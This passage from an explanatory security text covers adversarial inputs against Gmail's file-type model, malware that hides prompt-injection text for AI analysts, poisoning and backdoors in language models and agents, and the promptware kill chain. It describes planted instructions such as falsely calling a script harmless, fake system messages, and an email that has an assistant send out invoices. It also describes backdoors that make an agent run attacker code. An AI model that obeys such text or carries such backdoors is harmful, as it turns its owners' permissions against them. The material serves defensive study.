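$$z' \in A(z), \qquad f(\phi(z')) \in T.$$

The attacker may still work out the best changes to the features first, but *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* stresses that these changes are useful only if he can build a real file that has them.

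This condition makes the attack harder by limiting which features the attacker can change, but easier by allowing larger changes. Suppose each feature in the linear example counts something the attacker can add but not remove, because the malware needs what is already there. He can then use only the features with negative weights. If there are 500 of these, adding 0.1 to each lowers the score by 0.5, to +0.3, and the classifier still blocks the file. But he has no reason to stop at 0.1, and adding 0.2 to each lowers the score to −0.2, so the classifier lets the file through.

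Nasr and colleagues count the bytes they change, though they acknowledge that the count doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. They use it because it lets them compare defences and because a model that fails after a few altered bytes is clearly fragile.

### The Gmail study

Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's malware detection with Google's permission. Gmail first scans each attachment for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type, because running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. If Magika labels a PDF as some other type, the PDF scanner may never examine it. The attacker then has to fool only Magika, which is much easier than fooling the scanner.

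Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. Its makers had said that they had not designed it to resist adversarial inputs, and they had invited people to send them some. At the time of the attack, Gmail used the same weights as the public version, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack on this part of Gmail without breaking into any system.

The researchers took ten files of each of the 113 types Magika recognised, 1,130 in all. They used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried different values for them, and kept the values that worked best. At first they ignored whether the files would still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of the files, and for more than half of them fewer than three bytes were enough.

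The researchers then repeated the attack on seven common file formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing only bytes that did not affect how the file worked, such as those in comments. They succeeded in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, and in all cases by changing more. Office documents needed the most changes.

These rates are for fooling Magika, not for getting malware through Gmail. To test the whole system, the researchers used one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus programs did not detect it. They had to remove ".pdf" from its name, since Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, and alter the file to get past older tools for identifying file types. Gmail then delivered it to another of their accounts. It opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore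 the ending first. One delivered file shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. The researchers also did not check that the malware still did its harm in all the formats, only in the files used for this demonstration.

### Defending Gmail's file-type model

The simplest defence was to stop using the published weights. Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random starting point, so the attacker had to rely on attacks transferring from substitute models. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, but an attacker who trained more substitutes could get close to the white-box results. Changing the network's structure or which parts of the file it reads also made the attack harder, though a determined attacker could again compensate by training more substitutes.

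The researchers also tried adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial inputs to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15 bytes. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time. Even a two-point drop in accuracy would misroute many files on a service as large as Gmail.

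Their best defence scrambles each file in blocks of 16 bytes before the model reads it, using a secret key and one round of the encryption standard AES. Identical blocks still come out identical, so a model trained on scrambled files can learn to recognise the different types. But an attacker without the key cannot work out how changing a byte will affect the model's input. To test this, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and crafted files to fool all of them at once. They had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Using more rounds of AES made the model much less accurate.

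Google deployed this defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work there. However, an attacker who obtained the model and its key could carry out a white-box attack again, and one who could query Gmail often enough would not need a substitute model. Random changes also cause some misclassifications if there are enough of them. The researchers wanted to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, not to solve the general problem, which remains unsolved after more than a decade of research.

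The PDF that Gmail delivered was both malware and an adversarial input. It was malware because of what it would do on the recipient's computer, and an adversarial input because it fooled Magika, which read the file without running it. The two problems need separate fixes, since deleting the PDF leaves Magika as easy to fool as before, and the PDF would still be harmful if Magika's input were scrambled. A file can also be an adversarial input without being malware. Nasr and colleagues drew their 1,130 files from Magika's general test set, and a harmless spreadsheet that Magika misclassifies after a few deliberate changes is also an adversarial input.

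### Malware that carries text for AI analysts

Security teams also give suspicious files to language models and ask what the code does or whether it is malicious. An attacker can put text in the file for the model to read, just as an intruder can plant text in a security log. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examines malware of this kind for Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. He counts 84 samples, in four families, that Talos collected from January 2025 through July 2026.

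The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that opens a reverse shell. Its author put a comment at the top, addressed to language models, that describes the script as a harmless prime number generator. It has no code for generating primes, and the comment has no effect when the script runs.

Other attackers try to stop the analysis instead of influencing its conclusion. *GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. In one of the script's comments, the group had written a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group wanted a language model to refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a North Korea-linked program for Apple computers that contains 38 fake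 system messages about memory errors, expired tokens and other faults. A model that treated these as genuine might abandon the analysis. ESET also mentions a software package whose author repeated one sentence tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window so that the model could not process the code that followed.

All of this text is adversarial input, and most of it is also prompt injection. Filling the context window with a repeated sentence is less clearly prompt injection, since it can work even if the model does not treat the sentence as an instruction.

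It is hard to tell how common such malware is, because the 84 samples are a count of what Talos found, not a share of all malware. According to Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), the tool searches data about files, including text extracted from them, for signs such as the web addresses of model providers or sentences directed at AI systems. It would miss an adversarial input that consists of a few altered bytes, like the PDF in the Gmail study. It also picks up malware that uses language models as tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes one such program, CLOSEDQUORUM, which asks four commercial models to vote on what it should do next. A count of "AI-integrated malware" that includes both malware that targets models and malware that uses them is a poor measure of how often attackers target a model's logic.

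Some samples may be experiments. Information Security Buzz describes one from June 2025 that contained a message telling the model to report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research, which analysed the sample, could only speculate about the reason, and listed technical curiosity as one possibility.

There is better evidence that attackers copy the technique from one another. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL appeared, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Help Net Security reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to an instructor in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. The text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

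In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This figure doesn't measure how much of such malware gets past a company's defences, which usually include more than a language model. ESET describes what the group in Ukraine was trying to do, but doesn't report that any scanner stopped reading.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this text, because it has to be in plain language for a model to read it. The argument is convincing for known phrases such as the FRUITSHELL comment, which an ordinary text search will find, but less so for new wordings. Recognising those may take another language model, which would also read the attacker's text.

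### Whether real attackers use adversarial inputs

Security practitioners have often doubted that research on adversarial inputs matters to them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) defend this doubt, though they want better research rather than less of it. They argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. An attacker will choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom calculating a gradient.

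Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI, and found none that resulted from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's detector for phishing sites, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

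This is good evidence that old tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The samples were pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would not include a page optimised well enough for the detector to confidently label it legitimate. The incident database has a similar limitation, because victims are unlikely to report attacks they never noticed. The researchers concede that they cannot yet prove their claim.

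Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger argument about the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get past an anti-phishing model with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human work.

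The design of real systems also makes attacks harder. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that rely on repeated queries. The final decision depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer has trouble telling which changes helped.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detection systems. It argues that a real attacker has no access to a deployed model's gradients and cannot query a system that was never meant for outsiders. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

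Gmail was an exception to the claim about access. Google had published Magika's weights, and Magika was easier to fool than the PDF scanner, so Nasr and colleagues present it as a case where an attacker *should* use gradients. However, they were researchers, and they agree that very few real attackers are known to have used them. Their demonstration also supports the point about layers, because they had to deal with the file name and the older detection tools as well as alter a few bytes.

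The malware in the Talos collection is stronger evidence against the view that attackers leave models alone. At least some of the people who wrote it were real attackers trying to influence a model's output. They needed only a comment in plain English, not gradients, weights or queries. This is what we would expect from the cost argument, since a comment takes almost no effort to add and may be worth adding even if it usually fails. The comment does carry some risk for the attacker, because a defender who knows the phrase can search for it and find malware they might otherwise have missed.

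Apruzzese and colleagues may well be right that real attackers don't compute gradients, but attackers already use adversarial inputs in the wider sense. A phisher who redesigns a page by hand until a detector lets it through has made an adversarial input without calculating anything. Much of the disagreement comes from treating gradient-based attacks and adversarial inputs as the same thing.

Attackers may also be using methods other than text that the recent cases don't show. Text addressed to a model is easy to find and understand, whereas a few optimised bytes in a comment look like any other unimportant data. Sophos, a security company, lists a case from its work up to June 2026 in which an attacker used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to help evade detection. Such tools could make gradient attacks easier, though they could do the same for simpler methods.

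For the company with the attachment classifier, the immediate priority is to avoid depending on any single model. Juraj Janosik of ESET makes this point in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* (2026), and adds that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. The company could also check its own mail for attachments optimised to fool the classifier, by taking malware that the classifier missed, blanking out the comments and unused fields, and running the classifier again. If it now labels many of these files malicious, and ordinary files rarely change label after the same edits, somebody has probably been adapting malware to the classifier.

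## Attacks that change what a model has learned or computes

An attacker who relies on adversarial inputs has to adapt every file he sends past the company's attachment classifier. He may not have to if he can change the classifier itself by corrupting its training examples, changing its weights, or editing its computational graph. Any of these can produce the same wrong answer, but they require access to different parts of the system, and retraining does not always undo the damage.

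### Three aims of data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues divide these attacks by their aim. Let $h_{\theta'}(x)$ be the answer a model trained on poisoned data gives to an input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct answer.

- *Availability poisoning* makes the model worse in general, so that $h_{\theta'}(x) \neq y$ for many ordinary inputs.
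- *Targeted poisoning* changes the answer to one input, or a few, that the attacker picked in advance.
- *Backdoor poisoning* teaches the model to respond to a trigger. If $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ is the answer the attacker wants, then for nearly every ordinary input

$$h_{\theta'}(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{\theta'}(\tau(x)) = t.$$

Availability poisoning might make the company's classifier so unreliable that the engineers switch it off. Targeted poisoning might get one piece of ransomware past the classifier, while a backdoor would let through any file to which the attacker adds the trigger. A backdoor must satisfy both equations, because the engineers would soon notice a classifier that satisfied only the second by labeling every file clean.

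The earliest attack that Vassilev and colleagues list is a 2006 availability attack on Polygraph, a research system that wrote signatures for worms, which are malware that copies itself between computers over a network. Polygraph collected suspicious traffic, looked for strings of bytes that the samples shared, and turned them into a signature that a firewall could use. Harmless traffic inevitably got into the collection, but Polygraph's makers reported that it could cope even if 80% of the samples were noise.

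Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed in simulations that 50% noise was enough to defeat Polygraph if the noise was deliberate. Each time their worm sent out a copy of itself, it also sent a decoy that shared many bytes with that copy but lacked the ones the worm needed to break in. Polygraph tended to build its signatures from the shared bytes, which were different in the next copy, so it could no longer reliably produce useful signatures. As with the linear classifier, resistance to random noise was a poor guide to resistance to chosen noise. Unlike the worm, the decoys were not malware, because they broke into nothing and did their damage as training data.

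Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training, but they describe three real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to corrupt its spam filter. Somebody also submitted many slightly different samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from what strangers sent them, as the company's classifier does. As they describe the cases, none involved a hidden trigger.

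The company has one advantage over Tay. An outsider can send it attachments but cannot choose their labels, which might come from an antivirus program. Attacks under this restriction, known as clean-label poisoning, usually need more examples. But Vassilev and colleagues cite research that used such attacks to plant backdoors in several malware classifiers, and two standard methods of filtering out poisoned examples did not work against them.

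### How much poison a language model needs

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data. A simple theory would give $a = 2$. A little poison shifts the best weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the error near its minimum grows with the square of that shift, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. But in each case the damage depended on the share, so an attacker who wants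 to make a model worse in general needs more bad text as the training set grows.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a backdoor depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that the share mattered more. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

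The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes the text noticeably worse.

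One plausible explanation is that clean text does little to counteract a backdoor. It contains countless examples of how to continue an ordinary sentence, which correct the model when poisoned examples alter its ordinary behavior, but almost none of what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned ones.

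Whether the attack worked also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when researchers taught one model to switch from English to German after a trigger and fine-tuned another to comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results do not show that 250 documents could plant any backdoor in any model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that a 13-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

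Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls.

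One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own employees would supply in their requests. With the company-name trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare characters, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts. None of the poisoned models issued the command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

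Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a 92.7% chance of at least one success is compatible with an average success rate per attempt as low as about 8%. But an agent in daily use would meet the trigger many times, so the measure is not unrealistic. More surprisingly, clean fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. It was weak straight after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands, and fine-tuning taught it that format. A developer who tested the model before fine-tuning could easily have missed the backdoor.

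A 0.1% share of poison in this experiment came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed in their gibberish experiment. With 2,500 documents, the rare-character backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not try the company-name trigger with so few documents. They also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of behaviour.

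An attacker must also get their documents into the training set. Earlier work studied Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pre-training collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead tracks text planted on ordinary web pages as it is crawled, extracted and filtered. Hu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that such text can reach realistic training sets. The poisoned documents in their own study read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter for odd formatting would probably miss them.

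The finished model file shows no sign of the poisoning. It contains exactly the weights that the developer's training produced, so its checksum is correct and the developer will vouch for it. Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor only if the developer first finds and removes the poisoned documents, because training on the same data would recreate it.

### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who controls the model file can alter the model without using the original training data, either by training it further on their own examples or by editing individual weights. They can then publish the result as a free pre-trained model. This changes the file's weights but adds no new operations. A checksum reveals the change only if the engineers have one from before the alteration, so it doesn't help if the supplier altered the model before publishing it.

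Some attackers can influence the weights without controlling the whole file. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send changes that plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report that most of these backdoors do not last unless the attacker's devices keep taking part regularly.

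Someone who controls the training program can also plant a backdoor using only clean examples, by choosing the order in which the model sees them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes this attack. Inspecting the training data would not reveal it, although the resulting weights differ from those honest training would have produced.

### What survives retraining

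Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared backdoors planted in image classifiers by poisoning the training data, changing the weights by hand, or changing the architecture, the design that determines the computational graph. The trigger in each case was a small checkerboard in the corner of the picture. They tested the models on pictures from ten classes, then examined what happened when an unsuspecting user trained a model further.

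| How the backdoor got in | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning on clean data | After retraining all weights on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | fades slowly | gone |
| Weights changed by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% | gone after one pass through the data | gone |
| Changed architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | remains | remains |

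Guessing at random would give 10%, so the trigger made two of the models useless. These accuracy figures are the best of 50 training runs for each attack, on the reasonable assumption that an attacker would pick the best one too.

For the fine-tuning test, the researchers took classifiers trained on German traffic signs and trained them further on Belgian ones. For the retraining test, they discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture on photographs of faces. A backdoor in the architecture survived because the user had kept the architecture. To remove it, the user has to replace the architecture as well as the weights. A careful engineer who distrusts a stranger's weights but copies the stranger's code for the architecture could therefore still get the backdoor.

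The fine-tuning column has exceptions. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning, and others that survived additional safety training in language models. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents also kept their backdoors. Fine-tuning on clean data may therefore remove a backdoor from the weights, but the company cannot count on it. Changes to the architecture can also fail to survive training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that in some of their less careful designs, honest training adjusted the weights to cancel the backdoor.

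A malicious change to a model's computational graph is easier to find in principle than one in its weights, because an engineer can list the graph's operations and compare them with the published design. In practice, the comparison is harder because public code contains several versions of even standard architectures, with small differences that are probably innocent. Software also designs some modern architectures, and these can be hard for a person to follow. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that no mainstream benchmark labels the malicious parts of altered graphs in detail, so it is hard to measure whether a repair has removed all of them.

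### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary attachment per million, and the engineers test the classifier on 10,000 attachments chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, they would need about three million attachments. Even then they might not notice anything. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 files, and the backdoor would typically add one more. An attacker who uses a long random string as his trigger can make it far rarer than one in a million.

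The chance that testing exposes a backdoor depends on whose inputs the engineers use. If the trigger is a path containing a company's name, it may be almost absent from a public test set but appear in, say, one of every hundred requests inside that company, or about 100 of every 10,000. Testing an agent on its future users' requests, on an isolated machine, is therefore much more likely to expose a backdoor aimed at those users than testing it on a public set.

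Defenders can also search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. One method looks for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern and work less well on triggers that vary from one input to the next. A more basic problem they report is that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, the attachment classifier may have correctly learned that files with a certain publisher's signature are clean, and a planted mark that makes files look clean would work in much the same way.

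*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result: if a trigger rule is too hard for a defender with the attacker's data and training method to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant by poisoning. The rule can be much more complicated than a fixed string. To plant the backdoor, the attacker labels a set of examples according to whether they contain the trigger and trains a model on them. The trained model is also a detector for the trigger, since anyone can submit an input and see whether the backdoor responds. A defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore train an equally good detector.

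In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and detection success rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

The company would have difficulty getting the labelled examples. If one attachment in a million contains the trigger, finding 250 triggered examples would take about 250 million attachments, and somebody would have to recognise the triggered ones. Investigators might obtain some after an attack, which could still help to find other victims. Kaneko's proof also covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of the training examples. A supplier who writes the weights directly can use cryptographic methods that the proof does not rule out. The company therefore has a reason to worry more about a dishonest supplier than about a stranger who sends it attachments,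 even if the resulting models behave alike.

### The altered graph as a test of the definition

HiddenLayer (2024) gave the name ShadowLogic to a backdoor made by altering a trained model's computational graph so that a trigger in the input overrides the model's normal answer. According to SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors*, the company built examples in an image classifier, an object detector and a small language model. The models performed normally until the trigger appeared. The object detector, for instance, then failed to detect a person.

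HiddenLayer says the backdoor survives fine-tuning, and later claimed it also survives model conversion. The firm has a commercial interest in making such attacks sound serious, but results from Bober-Irizar and colleagues independently support the fine-tuning claim.

There is a good case for calling a model with an altered graph a Trojan horse, a useful program that contains a hidden harmful function. HiddenLayer compares the graph to the instructions in a compiled program. The attacker stores a trigger and its effect in a useful file and induces the victim to run it. The altered graph also seems to meet the four conditions for malware, since the host carries out the added instructions without the owner's agreement and the attacker intends harm.

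The main reason not to class the altered model as malware is that its operations can affect less than a script's can. A Python script can delete a file or contact a server, whereas the arithmetic in an ordinary graph can change only the numbers that the model passes on. The TensorFlow graph that copies a private key is malware because its operations can do more than change those numbers. It is not convincing to argue only that the altered model runs no code outside its own operations, because a hostile Python script also uses only operations that Python provides.

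HiddenLayer describes a backdoor in ordinary computing as a deliberately added way around security controls that gives someone unauthorised access. The altered graph has some but not all of the features of a software backdoor.

| Premise | Software backdoor | Altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody planted it without the owner's agreement | yes | yes |
| It consists of stored instructions | yes | yes |
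| It responds to something the attacker knows, such as a password or a trigger | usually | yes |
| It gets around a security control | yes | only if the model serves as one |
| It gives the attacker access to the host or its data | yes | not by itself |

The company's attachment classifier is a security control, so an attacker who alters its graph to label files containing the trigger as clean has bypassed a control. The attacker still needs malware in the attachment to gain access to a computer. If someone alters the graph of a model that reads road signs, the car misreads the sign, but there may be no security control to bypass, and nobody gains access to the car's computer.

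The last row of the table can change if the model controls an agent. In the experiment of Hu and colleagues, software around the model would run any command the model produced, so a backdoor in the weights could give an attacker control of the host. The weights contained no stored instructions. The malware would be a program that the altered weights caused the agent to download. Whether a backdoor leads to access therefore depends on what other software does with the model's output, which cannot be determined from the model file alone.

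If malware means any hostile stored instruction, the altered graph qualifies, and the wider of NIST's definitions allows this reading. But the company would find it more useful to treat the graph as a model-altering attack. A scanner that watches system calls would probably record nothing unusual, and reinstalling the operating system would not help if the engineers then loaded the same model. They need to compare the graph with a trusted copy, then replace it and any other models built from it. Malware analysts' experience is still useful because analysts can find the planted operations in the file, whereas a backdoor learned from poisoned data exists only as numerical weights.

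## Prompt injection and the argument that it is malware

An attacker needs access to a model's training data or its file to plant a backdoor in it, but may need only an employee's email address to misuse a company's mail assistant. Some security researchers argue that the text of such an email is a new kind of malware, even though it is in plain English.

### How a stranger's mail becomes an instruction

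Suppose a stranger emails a company a question about a delivery and adds a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to send the latest invoices to an outside address. An employee then asks the company's assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant's software puts the stranger's email into the model's context window, and the model writes both the summary and a tool request to send the invoices. The software confirms that the assistant has permission to send mail and carries out the request.

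In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where an application will later read it, and the application's user is the victim. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, consider the indirect kind more dangerous in practice because one planted document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

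People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, applies it only where an application joins trusted and untrusted text. The invoice email needs no jailbreak, since forwarding invoices is an ordinary office task. Other attacks need both injection and jailbreaking. In one demonstration, researchers planted a support ticket that a programmer's AI coding tool would later summarise. In the ticket, they asked the tool to look for "apples", which they defined in a way that matched secret access keys. The tool might have refused a plain request for keys.

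The planted text can take effect later. Nassi and colleagues describe a demonstration against Google's assistant in which the title of a calendar invitation contained instructions to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then open a video call that filmed him. The delay helps the attacker because some applications restrict which tools a model can use while it is processing an outsider's text.

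In these attacks, the attacker doesn't break into an account, because the assistant already has the permissions he needs. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when an attacker gets it to use authority that he lacks. An older kind of example is a print service that can read every file on a server and prints a confidential one for a user who isn't allowed to open it. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions before printing.

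The assistant is harder to fix because the software can't tell whose words led the model to write a tool request. A request to send the invoices looks the same whether the employee or the stranger asked for it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do. He quotes a rule from an online discussion in which Willison took part: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The company would not let a stranger send its invoices, so the assistant shouldn't be able to send them after reading a stranger's mail.

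The rule would also stop the assistant from sending a customer the invoice he asked for by mail, which is the kind of work the company bought it to do. An employee would have to approve each such reply.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, which also works by mixing data with instructions. A shop's website might build a database command by putting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the text early, and the database will treat the rest of the input as part of the command.

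SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder where the visitor's text will go. The database interprets the command before it reads the text. It then uses the text only as a value, whatever it contains, so a quotation mark is searched for like any other character.

A language model has no such placeholder. If $s$ is the system prompt, $q$ the employee's question and $d$ the stranger's mail, the model computes

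$$p(t \mid s \,\Vert\, q \,\Vert\, d),$$

the probability of each possible next token $t$ given all three texts joined end to end. The developer can put labels around $d$ to mark it as data, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. They change the probabilities without limiting what $d$ can do. Training the model to give priority to the system prompt has the same weakness. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. This is a gloomier view than the NCSC took two years earlier, when, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), it suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future".

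A defence that only lowers the odds of a successful attack is much weaker against someone who can try again. Suppose 1% of injected emails get past it. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63% chance that at least one works, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. A correctly written parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection however many times the attacker tries.

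David C's argument applies to models that process everything as one sequence, so a different design could make it outdated. Nassi and colleagues review several attempts at such a design. Some researchers represent instructions and data differently inside the model, while others use one model for the user's request and a second for untrusted text. Nassi and colleagues say this kind of separation does prevent injection but heavily restricts what the application can do. A less restrictive option is for the assistant to fix its list of steps before it opens any mail. A stranger's text then can't add a step, though it may still change the contents of one, such as what a reply says.

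SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears that companies are now repeating this with language models. He also suggests that engineers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection, because that leads them to look for a fix that doesn't exist. The argument that prompts can be malware supports the view he wants engineers to abandon.

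### The promptware argument

Nassi and colleagues use the name *promptware* for any input, including images and audio, that somebody gives a language-model application in order to misuse its permissions. They don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it can be put like this:

Premise 1: A language model executes the prompts it receives.

Premise 2: A prompt can persist in an application, spread to others and carry out an attacker's objective.

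Premise 3: Whatever a computer system executes, and does these things, is malware.

Conclusion: Prompts of this kind are malware.

Their main support for the second premise is a *kill chain*, a list of the stages an attack goes through. They adapted it from one that the arms company Lockheed Martin drew up for ordinary intrusions. The first version of their paper has five stages and the second has seven, which could look like this for the company's assistant:

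| Stage | What the planted text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | enters the context window | the software fetches a stranger's mail |
| Privilege escalation | gets around the model's training to refuse | the mail presents a forbidden task as role-play |
| Reconnaissance | finds out what the model can reach | the model lists the mailboxes it can search |
| Persistence | stays where the application will read it again | the mail remains in the archive |
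| Command and control | makes the model fetch new instructions | the assistant keeps opening a web page the attacker edits |
| Lateral movement | reaches other users, programs or devices | the assistant copies the text into its replies |
| Actions on objective | does what the attacker wanted | the assistant sends out the invoices |

Nassi and colleagues compared this chain with 36 studies and incidents from 2023 to January 2026. In the abstract, they report that "at least twenty-one" attacks completed at least four stages, but in the introduction they report 15. Their tables support 22, of which 13 completed four stages and nine completed five. The 15 are those from 2025 and 2026, and the other seven are from 2024. None of the 36 completed more than five stages.

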